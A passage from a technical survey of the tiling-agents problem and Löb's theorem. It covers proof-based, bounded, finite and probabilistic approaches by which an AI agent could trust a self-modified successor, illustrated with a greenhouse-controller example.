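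The drawback is that T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. T₀ can prove that if the condition held for every n, the old argument would lead to a contradiction. It can therefore prove that the condition fails for some n, which means that ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then T₀ is consistent but not sound. An agent that reasons in T₀ can prove that a search through all the proofs of ZF will eventually find a contradiction, so it could justify a plan to turn on the heating as soon as the search ends. If ZF is consistent, the search would never end and the plants would freeze.

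In the second construction, parametric polymorphism, every agent uses the same theory. This theory starts from a base theory whose axioms are true of the natural numbers and adds a symbol κ, which stands for some natural number that no axiom specifies. It also assumes that if κ is greater than 0, then whatever the theory itself proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

This theory is consistent, although it looks dangerously close to one that asserts its own soundness. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold vacuously. Now suppose all the axioms hold when κ is n. Then everything the theory proves is true when κ is n. When κ is n + 1, κ − 1 is n, so everything the theory proves is true of κ − 1, and the new axioms hold for n + 1 as well. By induction, they hold for every value of κ.

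Suppose each version of the greenhouse controller acts only on a proof that its action keeps the temperature in range for the next κ minutes. The parent considers a successor that will take over in one minute. The parent knows that the successor will have a proof covering κ minutes. If κ is above 0, the parent may conclude from this that the temperature will stay in range for κ − 1 minutes after the handover. It can check the minute before the handover itself, so the two periods together cover the κ minutes it needs. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The parent can therefore approve the successor, and the successor can approve the next program by the same argument.

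The designers can see that the chain is safe for any number of minutes, because they can let κ be as large as they like. The controller can't see this, because it never learns whether κ is a billion or 0. It is also hard to see what belief about greenhouses a sentence about κ would express. Both constructions show that an endless chain is possible, but neither gives an agent a theory it would make sense to hold.

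Fallenstein and Soares consider a later result of Fallenstein's more promising. It gives an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is reliable for a limited class of sentences. These sentences have the form "for every time t, ψ(t)", where a program can check ψ(t) for any given t. Their example of ψ(t) is "Up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world".

A comparison of two plans by total discounted utility can be rewritten in this form, even though it involves infinite sums. With utilities between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, a plan's total discounted utility is at most 10, of which at most about 3.5 can come after the first ten steps. Plan A is at least as good as plan B if and only if, for every pair of times t and t′, A's discounted utility up to t plus the most that could still follow is at least B's discounted utility up to t′. A program can check each of these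 inequalities if the expected utilities and discount factors are computable fractions. The sequence can therefore support an endless series of upgrades for an agent with discounted goals. It does not cover a goal such as "someone presses the button at some time", the sort of claim that caused the procrastination paradox, because no finite period of waiting can refute it.

### Proofs that license action without being called true

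The parent's argument combines two tasks that are easier to treat separately, relying on what another reasoner has proved and letting that reasoner act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) begins with the first. A machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the machine's own theory T, and the machine may act once it has established a sentence A. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine knows Prov(A) but can't infer A, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed. The machine can have the same problem without an assistant if it finds a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A itself is too long for anyone to write out.

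Letting Prov(A) license whatever A licenses easily fixes both cases. But the machine might be able to prove "A or Prov(A)" without being able to prove either half. It might also prove that, for every number n, T proves A(n), and still be unable to prove "for every n, A(n)". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory could always prove the second statement when it proves the first. Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the relevant kind can. Let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". T can prove that it proves every A(n), because either n encodes no such proof, which a computation confirms, or it does, in which case T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then prove "for every n, A(n)", it would prove its own consistency.

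Deleting every "Prov" from a sentence before deciding whether it justifies an action would be unsafe, because the deletion can make a true sentence false. For example, PA proves the true sentence "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting "PA proves" from both halves gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

An agent also fails if it counts an action as acceptable whenever the action is safe or T proves that it is acceptable. Under this definition, a proof in T that an action is acceptable makes it acceptable, and T can prove this. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that any given action is acceptable, even if it is unsafe.

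Weaver instead adds a new predicate, written □A, for "A is assertible", meaning that A has a perfect rational justification. Its main rules are:

- From A, infer □A.
- "A and B" is assertible exactly if A and B both are, and likewise for "or".
- "For every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly if every A(n) is.
- If A → B and A are assertible, so is B.

The rules do not allow the step back from □A to A. For sentences that involve □, Weaver also drops the law of excluded middle, by which every sentence is either true or false.

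These omissions keep the system out of a version of the liar paradox. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L held, it would be assertible by the first rule and not assertible by its own definition, so the system proves that L is false, and "L is false" is therefore assertible. The system would contradict itself if it also proved that L is not assertible, since that statement is equivalent to L. It could prove this if it were allowed to infer L from □L, because L is false and □L would then have to be false too.

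Weaver also adds an axiom that the system's other axioms are all assertible. The system then proves that each of its own theorems is assertible, by going through any proof line by line. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because "assertible" is weaker than "true". He also gives agents a "box rule", under which □A ("A is assertible") licenses any action that A licenses. The machine can then act on its assistant's report, because Prov(A) gives □A. It can also act on "A or Prov(A)", because each half gives □A. If it proves that every A(n) has a proof, it can infer □(for every n, A(n)).

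The agent acts on □A without having established A, so it matters whether □A could hold for a false A. Weaver proves that if the base theory is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, the system never proves □A, □□A, or A with any longer row of boxes in front. Consistency alone is not enough, because PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but the system built on it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

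Letting the second agent act is harder than accepting one report from it, because the parent has to endorse all of its future decisions. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to forbid the second agent to act. In the greenhouse, the new program would search for proofs and advise the old controller, which would still operate the valve. This works as long as the old controller can keep up with the advice and take every necessary action itself.

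If the successor must act, Weaver assigns each agent a number of boxes, one more than its successor's. The first agent acts only on a proof that its action leads to □…□G with κ₁ boxes, and the second needs only κ₂ boxes, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. The first agent can then reason that the second will act only on a proof that its action leads to G with κ₂ boxes in front. Whatever has a proof is assertible, which adds one box and gives the κ₁ boxes the first agent needs.

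κ₁ could be 10 for a chain of ten agents, but ordinary natural numbers don't work for an endless chain because they cannot decrease forever. Every finite part of the list of conditions is consistent, so the whole list is too, but the numbers that satisfy it must be "nonstandard", a kind found in unusual models of arithmetic. Weaver sees the same nonstandard character in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two constructions and thinks it is probably unavoidable without a fundamental change to the problem.

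### A program that accepts its own copy

One approach is to require less of the parent than a proof that everything will go well. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, by the forum user cousin_it, reduces the problem to a small game. A program X gets one of two questions: "Would you like some chocolate?" or "Here is the text of a program Y. Do you accept it as your successor?" X is a winner if it answers yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. X may consult an oracle that reports whether PA proves a given statement, so computing time is not a constraint.

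Some winners are easy to write. X could refuse every successor, or accept only exact copies of itself, but then it could never improve. X could instead accept Y if PA proves that Y is a winner. This is a simplified version of the rule that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents use, and it fails in the same way, because PA cannot prove that an X with this rule is a winner.

A weaker test would have X accept Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X now accepts itself, since the sentence is trivial when Y is X, but it also accepts every other program, including those that refuse chocolate. Suppose PA proves the sentence for some Y. Then X accepts Y, and since a winner accepts only winners, Y is a winner if X is. The sentence therefore follows from its own provability. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves the sentence for every Y.

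The criterion that works is based on how many steps it takes a program to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, in three if it accepts a program that accepts such a program, and so on. X says yes to chocolate, and accepts Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X, meaning that for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, then Y can't either.

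X is a winner if PA is sound. It can't lose in one step, because it takes the chocolate. So no program it accepts can lose in one step, which means X can't lose in two. Then no program it accepts can lose in two steps, so X can't lose in three, and so on for every number of steps.

X accepts a copy of itself because PA only has to prove that if X can't lose within n steps, then X can't lose within n steps. This is a tautology, so proving it requires no trust in anyone's proofs. X also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner, since such a program never loses.

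Löb's theorem does not defeat this criterion as it defeated the previous one. If X accepts Y and can't lose within n + 1 steps, then Y can't lose within n steps. The criterion would follow from its own provability only if this held with n in both places, but acceptance guarantees Y's safety for one step fewer than X's. A program that refuses chocolate loses in one step, whereas X cannot, so the sentence PA would have to prove about that program is false.

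Löb's theorem also lets X accept a rewritten version of itself. Let X′ be a program with different code that applies the same test but compares successors with itself instead of with X. If PA proved that X and X′ can lose in the same numbers of steps, they would accept the same successors, and so they could in fact lose in the same numbers of steps. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they can, so X accepts X′.

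In reply to a commenter, cousin_it explained that the steps in the test count successors, not computing time. The commenter had suggested a program that first runs X to the end and then refuses chocolate. This program always takes longer than X, so it seems to pass the test, but it loses at once when steps count successors. Wei proposed a different rule, which accepts Y if PA proves that Y always takes the chocolate and that Y accepts only programs that X accepts. The two rules are not equivalent, because cousin_it found a program that the step-counting rule accepts and Wei's rejects.

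*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) uses the same game but redefines a "good" program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that can be proved good in this new sense. Payor's program takes the chocolate and accepts a successor if it finds a proof that the successor is good. To accept itself, it has to prove that every successor it accepts has a proof of being good. This is trivial, because it accepts a successor only when it finds such a proof.

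The definition of "good" mentions itself only inside "there is a proof that", so one can construct it in the same way as the sentence L. By Löb's theorem, all notions of "good" that fit the definition are provably equivalent. A commenter noticed this and withdrew his objection that programs using different notions would distrust each other. Unlike the rule "safe or provably acceptable", the definition does not admit everything, because a good program must take the chocolate whatever anyone has proved.

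Payor's program accepts the original proof-seeking program and everything that program accepts. Neither his program nor cousin_it's ever proves that all its descendants will take the chocolate. That conclusion follows only if the theory is sound, an assumption that the argument's readers supply and the programs do not. The programs cannot establish that the test they apply is adequate. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked more of a parent, which had to prove that its goal would be achieved, but the weaker test may be enough for designers who already trust PA.

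Payor calls his result brittle and notes that the idea is at least 13 years old. For example, his program rejects a successor that accepts Y if it finds a proof that a proof of Y's goodness exists. Such a successor is harmless if the theory is sound. But to approve it, the program would have to show that whenever the theory proves that a proof exists, the proof does exist, and Löb's theorem rules that out. Payor hopes that showing in advance that a proof will exist is a widely useful method, and that it works here not only because the successor searches for proofs as its parent does.

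## Whether a finite universe removes the logical obstacle

Löb's theorem holds for theories that include PA, and PA describes infinitely many numbers. The greenhouse controller will only ever deal with finitely many of them, because its memory and any successor's memory are finite, and by Lloyd's estimates the observable universe can hold only a finite number of bits. Hibbard argues that an agent in such a universe can pursue its goals without PA, and so avoid the Löbian obstacle.

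### From finitely many bits to a decidable theory

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard allows the universe 10^124 bits over the next trillion years, which gives it at most 2^(10^124) states. He divides the same period into roughly 10^62 time steps. There cannot be more possible actions or observations than states, and a history cannot have more steps than the period does, so there are finitely many histories. A policy picks one of finitely many actions for each history, so there are finitely many policies. There are also finitely many programs, and finitely many utility functions if utilities can take only values that the universe could store.

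The next step concerns logic. A theory is decidable if some program can work out whether any given statement in its language is true, and complete if it proves every true statement. PA is neither, assuming it is consistent. A theory of finitely many objects, fully described, is both, because "for every x" can give way to a list of cases joined by "and", and "there is an x" to a list joined by "or". Hibbard illustrates this with an arithmetic that has only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and in which 2 + 1 = 0. In this arithmetic, the statement "for every x there is a y with x + y = 0" becomes

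(0+0=0 or 0+1=0 or 0+2=0) and (1+0=0 or 1+1=0 or 1+2=0) and (2+0=0 or 2+1=0 or 2+2=0)

Each bracket contains one true case, so the statement is true. The same procedure shows whether any other statement about the three numbers is true or false. It never makes both a statement and its negation true, so the theory is also consistent.

A finite theory of this kind is not a fragment of PA, because PA's axiom that no number plus 1 equals 0 is false in it. Any finite arithmetic must violate some axiom of PA, since those axioms together imply that there are infinitely many numbers.

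Hibbard argues that Gödel's second theorem does not apply to the finite theory T because T cannot express its own consistency. The statement "no proof in T ends in a contradiction" refers to infinitely many proofs, each encoded as a number, and a finite domain has numbers for only some of them. Restricting the statement to proofs that have numbers would leave out some that an agent can complete, because it can work through a proof too long to encode while keeping only part of it in memory.

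The mathematics is right for any fixed limit on the size of the environment. But the parent in the Löbian argument needed the premise that everything its successor proves is true, and a theory that cannot talk about all of the successor's proofs cannot express that premise. The parent avoids Löb's theorem only because it cannot state this premise, so it has to approve the successor in some other way. Hibbard answers that "this successor keeps the temperature in range" is a statement about finitely many objects, which the decision procedure can settle directly.

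### Running the decision procedure

A claim about every string of 300 bits has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, cases. Lloyd's lower estimate of the universe's capacity, which leaves out gravity, is 10^90 bits, so a list of the cases would not fit even at one bit per case. 300 bits is very little data. If the greenhouse thermometer produces an 8-bit reading every minute, a claim about all possible readings over the next 38 minutes has more than 2^300 cases.

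The controller can check the cases one at a time, erasing each before going on to the next, instead of writing out the whole list. This saves memory but not time. A computer that had checked 10^18 cases a second since the big bang would have finished about 4 × 10^35 by now, fewer than there are possible sequences of 15 readings.

Hibbard concedes that the expanded statements may be too long to work with and hopes for shortcuts, which often exist. For example, if the replacement program closes the valve above 30 degrees before it does anything else, a few lines of reasoning about its code cover every possible sequence of readings. But an agent that reasons like this is searching for proofs again. Hibbard accepts this, and says that an agent with limited resources may have no decision procedure available and may fail to prove many true statements. He adds that it will never prove a contradiction,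 because its theory describes a finite domain.

That reassurance depends on the agent's axioms being correct. The tables of a theory this large are far too long to list, so equations and procedures have to replace them, and someone has to check that these are right. Hibbard considers this the same as checking any other algorithm in an AI system. But when a parent checks the algorithm a smarter program uses to reason, it faces the same task that led to the obstacle.

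The parent is also smaller than the universe, and often smaller than its successor. If a controller with one kilobyte of memory considers a replacement with two, just counting through the replacement's possible states requires a 16,384-bit counter, which is twice the size of the controller's memory.

The argument relies on the phrase "for a given finite limit", which raises a further difficulty because a parent may not know how large its descendants will become. Such a parent can set the limit at the size of the universe, as Hibbard does. Some of the objects he counts are then impossible to write down individually, because an arbitrary history from his collection would take about 10^186 bits. Or the parent can look for an argument that works at every size. Such an argument refers to numbers without an upper limit, and theories such as PA exist to handle those.

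### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a real agent stops searching once a proof gets too long. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that a version of the theorem still applies to such an agent.

Let S be a proof system that extends PA, writes numbers in binary and allows abbreviations. Write Prov_k(φ) for "φ has a proof in S of at most k characters". Let E(k) be large enough that whenever a sentence has a proof of k characters, S can prove within E(k) characters that such a proof exists. Finally, let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and f a computable function that eventually exceeds every multiple of E(c · log k), for every constant c. The theorem is:

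If S proves "for every k, if Prov_f(k)(p(k)), then p(k)", then there is a number k̂ such that S proves "for every k > k̂, p(k)".

The logarithm appears because a proof about a particular k must contain k written out, which takes about log k digits. Critch follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem while counting the characters in the proofs involved. The self-referring sentence L becomes a statement L(k), equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but more slowly than f. Each step lengthens the proofs a little, but the total stays within f(k) once k is large enough.

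Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in practical systems. If so, a limit of f(k) = √k easily meets the condition. When k is a trillion, √k is a million, while log k is about 40.

Suppose the greenhouse controller considers a family of successors, where the k-th one searches for proofs of up to k characters. Let p(k) be "if the k-th successor opens all the windows tonight, the plants survive". The controller seeks a single proof that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. By Critch's theorem, S would then prove p(k) for all large k, whether or not there is frost. If S is sound and opening the windows would kill the plants, no such general proof exists. Limiting the length of the successor's proofs therefore does not help a parent that seeks one argument covering every length limit.

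For any single limit n and single sentence φ, S proves "if φ has a proof of at most n characters, then φ". If φ has such a proof, S proves φ outright. If it has none, S can confirm this by checking every string of up to n characters. Without the length limit, Löb's theorem implies that S can prove the corresponding statement only if S proves φ. But the number of strings to check grows exponentially with n. Even with a two-character alphabet, a limit of 300 characters gives more strings than Lloyd's 10^90 bits.

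Critch's theorem also has a constructive use. FairBot is a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate when k is large enough, though they may seem bound to defect because each needs a proof about the other. Critch reports that none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked gave a valid argument that they cooperate. Let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs will find it and cooperate. S can prove this for every k from the programs' code, whereas a cautious parent cannot obtain the corresponding premise. By Critch's theorem, S therefore proves p(k) for all large k.

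Nobody has turned this into a usable number. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of Löb's conclusion must be than the proof of its premise. He also asks for a specific system in which one can prove a condition that Critch's proof assumes and then calculate k̂. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) calls for a general logic of provability that keeps track of proof lengths. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since formalized the theory of such programs in Lean, which checks every proof by computer. Where an outcome depends on an unsettled question about proof length, their theorem states that dependence.

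### The cost of ruling out a contradiction

A parent could choose one maximum proof length instead of covering proofs of every length. Suppose the replacement reasons in the same theory T as the controller and never uses a proof longer than n symbols. Let Con_T(n) be the statement that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction.

In *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016), the logician Pavel Pudlák reviews how long T's own proofs of this statement have to be. The main results cover consistent theories that contain a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise quickly:

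- For every such theory T there is a number ε > 0 such that every T-proof of Con_T(n) has at least n^ε symbols. Harvey Friedman found this bound in 1979.
- For many of these theories, including PA and ZF, there are T-proofs of Con_T(n) whose length is at most polynomial in n, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

In some proof systems, the bounds are much closer together. Ignoring constant factors, the shortest proof has at least n/(log n)² symbols and, for theories with finitely many axioms, at most n.

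The lower bound comes from a sentence D(n) that states "D(n) has no T-proof of at most n symbols". If D(n) had such a proof, it would be false, and T could also prove that it is false by checking the proof, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, D(n) is true and any T-proof of it has more than n symbols. Since T can derive D(n) from a statement of the form Con_T(n) in relatively few steps, that statement cannot have a very short proof either.

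The proof that gives the upper bound avoids listing exponentially many strings. T can define truth for sentences up to a given complexity, though no consistent theory of this kind can define truth for all its own sentences. This is enough because a proof of n symbols is too short to contain sentences above a certain complexity. T can then show that every line of such a proof is true, so none of the lines is "0 = 1".

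Gödel's second theorem follows from the lower bound. If T proved that no proof of any length ends in a contradiction, substituting a particular n would give a proof of Con_T(n) with about log n more symbols. For large n, that proof would be shorter than n^ε, which the lower bound rules out.

The parent originally wanted whatever the successor proves to be true. Consistency is a weaker condition, but it is nearly enough for claims that a computation can refute. Suppose the replacement has a proof that its code never opens the valve above 30 degrees, and this is false. Then the code opens the valve at, say, 31 degrees after some sequence of readings. That computation can be reproduced as a proof in T, and the two proofs together make a contradiction. If the controller has ruled out contradictions of that combined length, it can rely on the replacement's claim, at least for failures that would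 show up within a limited number of steps. It doesn't need to know which proof the replacement will find, so this form of trust meets the Vingean principle.

Limiting the length of the successor's proofs therefore lets the parent prove what it otherwise couldn't, but the length of the parent's proof depends on how strong its theory is. Suppose the parent wants to cover every proof that would fit in 10^90 bits. If its theory proves the successor's theory consistent, it only has to put a number of about 300 binary digits into a proof it already has. If the two theories are the same, the sharper lower bound implies that the parent's proof needs at least about 10^85 symbols, ignoring constants. A smaller limit allows a shorter proof, but the parent's proof still has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the successor's proofs.

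A weaker parent probably does worse. Pudlák conjectures that if T proves the consistency of S, then no polynomial limits the length of S's proofs of Con_T(n). *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) points out that if such conjectures hold, any proof in a weak system of PA's consistency up to some length will rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. Nobody has settled the conjecture even when T is S plus the axiom that S is consistent. Freund and Pakhomov explain why in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017). A proof in that case would also prove P ≠ NP, the claim, still unproved, that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

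Freund and Pakhomov show, however, that PA has polynomial-length proofs of finite consistency for a theory slightly stronger than itself. The extra axiom, "slow consistency", is a weakened form of the statement that PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove it. A parent that reasons in PA could therefore check such a successor up to any chosen n with a proof of moderate length, although it could never prove the successor's theory consistent outright.

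These bounds apply to theories with infinitely many numbers, so they do not directly cover Hibbard's finite theory. They do cover the general-purpose reasoning an agent is likely to use when it cannot list the cases. Because the universe is finite, for any fixed size some procedure would answer every question about a successor, but the parent may not have room to run it, and there may be no shorter proof.

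### Theories that assert their own consistency

Another approach keeps an infinite supply of numbers and gives up some arithmetic instead. Hibbard mentions the logician Dan Willard, who has studied theories that can state and prove their own consistency. Willard's *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) starts from an axiom that refers to itself: "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one". By Gödel's argument, adding such an axiom makes almost any ordinary theory inconsistent, and Willard looks for theories that stay consistent when it is added.

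Whether Gödel's theorems apply to a theory depends on which operations the theory assumes always have a result. Ordinary arithmetic assumes that every number has a next number and that every two numbers have a sum and a product. Multiplication matters because it produces large numbers quickly. Starting from 2 and squaring a hundred times gives a number with more than 10^30 binary digits, whereas doubling a hundred times gives one with 102. A theory that does not assume that products always exist may be unable to prove that the larger number exists, and Gödel's argument needs numbers large enough to encode long proofs about proofs.

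The exceptions also depend on the kind of proof. Ordinary proofs allow the step from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". The tableau method, which doesn't use this step, tries to construct a case in which a statement is false and counts the statement as proved if every attempt ends in a contradiction.

| Operations assumed always to have a result | What the theory can establish about itself |
|---|---|
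| None of the three | Some theories can establish that ordinary proofs never lead to a contradiction |
| Next number | Natural theories cannot do this for ordinary proofs |
| Next number and sum | Some theories can do it for tableau proofs |
| Next number, sum and product | Natural theories cannot do it even for tableau proofs |

These theories are stronger than the table suggests. Many of them can prove PA's theorems of the form "every number has property P", where a program can check whether any given number has P. The theorems must be reworded to treat "x times y is z" as a relation between three numbers, without assuming that such a z always exists.

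A controller with very little memory could easily do without the number that has 10^30 digits. Losing the step from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B" would hurt it more, because most long arguments rely on proving something once and then using it. Pudlák notes that eliminating the corresponding step from proofs in another format can lengthen them by more than any fixed tower of exponentials. The step also matters for trust in a successor. In the valve example, the controller derived a contradiction by combining the successor's proof with a computation, and a guarantee about tableau proofs does not automatically cover such combinations.

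Willard describes the axiom of self-consistency as a kind of instinctive faith that falls short of a full proof. The theory's consistency is one of its own axioms, and only a logician working outside the theory can show that this assumption is safe. This might be acceptable to an agent's designers, since they have to choose its axioms anyway. Hibbard does not rely on these theories, because they still have infinite domains.

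### Inaccurate models and slow reasoning

After presenting his finite logic, Hibbard suggests that agents in our universe have more serious problems: their models of the environment are inaccurate, their memory is limited, and they reason slowly. He also argues that proofs about the world only seem certain. Any such proof assumes that various observations have certain probabilities and that the agent's memory is reliable, and it cannot establish either assumption.

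The greenhouse controller has to be about 91% sure that the new program works before installing it. Suppose it has a flawless proof that the program will keep the temperature in range if its model of the greenhouse is correct, but it is only 90% confident in the model. If the program would fail whenever the model is wrong, the controller should keep the old one. A stronger theory of arithmetic would not change this decision, but a better thermometer might, by making the controller more confident in its model.

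Researchers who work on the obstacle can accept this example because they use proof mainly for claims about source code, where the model can be nearly exact. For such claims, the logical problem largely coincides with two of Hibbard's three practical problems. An equal successor that uses longer proofs is harder to approve because the parent needs more memory to hold its own proof and more time to find it.

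## Trusting a successor by expected utility

The greenhouse controller could act on its own estimates of how good its replacement's choices will be, without proving that the estimates are right. It doesn't need the certainty a proof would give, and Löb's theorem rules out the general proof it would want. Comparing expected utilities doesn't help if the agent must prove the comparison, as Fallenstein and Soares's agent must.

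### Belief in degrees

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic belief. His argument concerns a theory that can describe the probabilities it assigns to its own sentences. If Löb's theorem carried over, such a theory could prove "if φ has a probability of at least 0.9, then φ" only when it could prove φ. Let φ be "0 = 1". The theory disproves φ, so it assigns φ a probability near zero and can prove that this probability is below 0.9. It can therefore prove "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because it can disprove the first half, even though a consistent theory cannot prove 0 = 1. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on this observation and note that Armstrong did not show that any probabilistic agent trusts its successor.

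With probabilities in place of provability, the usual proof of Löb's theorem breaks down at fact (c), which is that T proves "if T proves a sentence, then T proves that it proves that sentence". In the probabilistic version, if a sentence has a probability of at least 0.9, the theory can be nearly certain only that the probability is above 0.9 minus some margin, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. The self-referring sentence L is now "if L has a probability of at least 0.9, then φ". Because of the margin, the proof establishes only "if L has a probability of at least slightly more than 0.9, then φ". This is weaker than L, so the proof can no longer conclude L.

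How accurately can an agent know its own probabilities? Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász answered this question in 2013. They proved that a language can contain a symbol P for the probabilities of its own sentences, including sentences about P, such that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

This is the reflection principle, which means that the agent is certain of its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a loophole in the logician Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, so it shows that such probabilities exist without giving a way to compute them.

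*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows how the principle handles paradoxical sentences. Let G be the sentence "G has a probability below 0.3". If G's probability were above 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, so it would be certain that G is false and give it a probability of 0. If the probability were below 0.3, the agent would be certain that G is true and give it a probability of 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.3. The agent is certain that the probability lies between 0.299 and 0.301, but can't tell whether it is below 0.3. If the agent knew the exact figure, it would know that G is false and give it a probability of 0, not 0.3.

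The agent can rely on the principle for each sentence but can't endorse it in general. The walkthrough reports that a contradiction follows if P assigns probability 1 to the general statement of its own reflection principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that P must assign probability 0 to the claim that it both obeys the laws of probability and satisfies a version of the reflection principle. So some of the difficulty that Gödel and Löb found in proof-based theories remains.

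In logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, a program assigns probabilities to sentences and improves them as it computes for longer. It treats each probability as the price of a share that will be worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The prices must not let any efficient trading program make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. One consequence is a self-trust property. The program's present probability for a sentence φ, conditional on its probability for φ being above p on some chosen later day, is at least about p. Its present estimate of a quantity also roughly equals the estimate it expects to make on the later day. Both relations become accurate in the limit.

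Suppose the controller is a logical inductor and will study the new program's text for another week. Given that it will then be more than 95% confident that the program never opens the valve above 30 degrees, it should now be about 95% confident or more. It doesn't have to know what it will find in the text, so this kind of trust meets the Vingean principle. The property is a probabilistic counterpart of "whatever T proves is true", which the proof-based parent could not write down. But it doesn't specify when the estimates become good, and Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. It also covers only forecasts, so an agent could trust its later estimates and still want to change how it will act on them.

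### From trusting forecasts to trusting choices

The first attempt to get tiling from logical induction used an agent that chooses between two actions at each step by their estimated utility. Under an extra assumption about these estimates, the agent eventually sees no gain in letting another program make its next k choices, for any fixed k. However, the agent has to be able to work out the other program's choices in advance, which excludes programs as powerful as itself. Nor can k grow over time, because trust over k steps combines k approximations, and the agent may not have had time to make them all accurate.

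A later forum post, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, looks only one step ahead. At each step, its agent chooses an action and the program that will choose next. The post argues that an agent that maximises expected utility will keep choosing successors that do the same, under four assumptions:

- The expected utility of "I take an action" equals that of the particular action the agent is going to take.
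- The environment is fair, so learning that the agent chooses an action is not in itself bad news about the results of that action.
- The agent can work out what a rival program would do next, and can do the same itself.
- Given that it will take a certain action, the agent's present estimate of utility agrees with the estimate it expects to have at the next step.

The first assumption can fail for an agent that asks what would have happened if it had acted differently while everything else stayed the same. Suppose such an agent plays matching pennies against a perfect predictor. It loses every round, and each time it sees that the other side would have won. It may come to value heads and tails at 0.5 each but "I choose a side" at 0.

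The third assumption, which the post calls strategy stealing, matters most for upgrades. In the post's example, the environment rewards a dance whose steps the agent only half remembers. If another program knows the dance and the agent can compute that program's next step, the agent can copy the step and has no reason to become the other program. If it can't compute the step, becoming the other program may be better, even though the environment is fair. The greenhouse controller can't compute what its successor would do next, so the proof doesn't cover the successors an agent would most like to assess.

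The proof requires the agent to take the best-looking action every time, but the post acknowledges that without occasional random actions, the agent's estimates for actions it never takes can become nonsense. The proof also treats several equalities as exact, though a logical inductor reaches them only in the limit. A commenter disputed the fourth assumption, and the post's author became less confident that it holds as widely as originally supposed.

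### What an agent does once its rewrites have taken effect

*Understanding Trust* separates tiling from learning. It examines when an agent with fixed prior beliefs would want to change its own later choices. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times, but Demski and colleagues also mean to cover people who trust an AI system and an AI system that lets people correct it.

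In this model, a policy responds to single observations instead of histories, and anything the agent remembers is part of the observation. A self-modifying action forces certain responses to other observations. Each such action has an imitation that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot might only pretend to resolder its circuits. The "effective policy" is the result of replacing every self-modifying action with its imitation and writing the forced responses directly into the policy, repeating this if a forced response is itself a self-modification.

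Suppose the greenhouse controller can run a routine at 7 a.m. that changes its response to a reading of 31 degrees from "valve half open" to "valve closed". In the effective policy, the response is "valve closed" from the start, and the controller still runs the routine at 7 a.m., but the routine rewrites nothing. Demski and colleagues assume that building rewrites into the policy in this way always ends in a single result, which excludes pairs of rewrites that keep undoing each other.

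The first assumption, policy fairness, is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. An environment may reward or punish an agent for what it does, but not for how it came to do it. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because an environment that penalized every agent for keeping its program would give any agent a reason to change its program.

Besides arbitrary fines, the assumption excludes some cases where an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents choose. If an engineer programs a response into a machine today, that may be evidence about what other engineers do, but if the machine works out the same response a thousand years later, that may instead be evidence about other advanced machines. The two cases could then have different expected utilities, although the machine behaves identically in both. A defender of the assumption can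 reply that a decision rule should at least trust itself in fair conditions before we ask how it handles other conditions.

### Two versions of updateless decision theory

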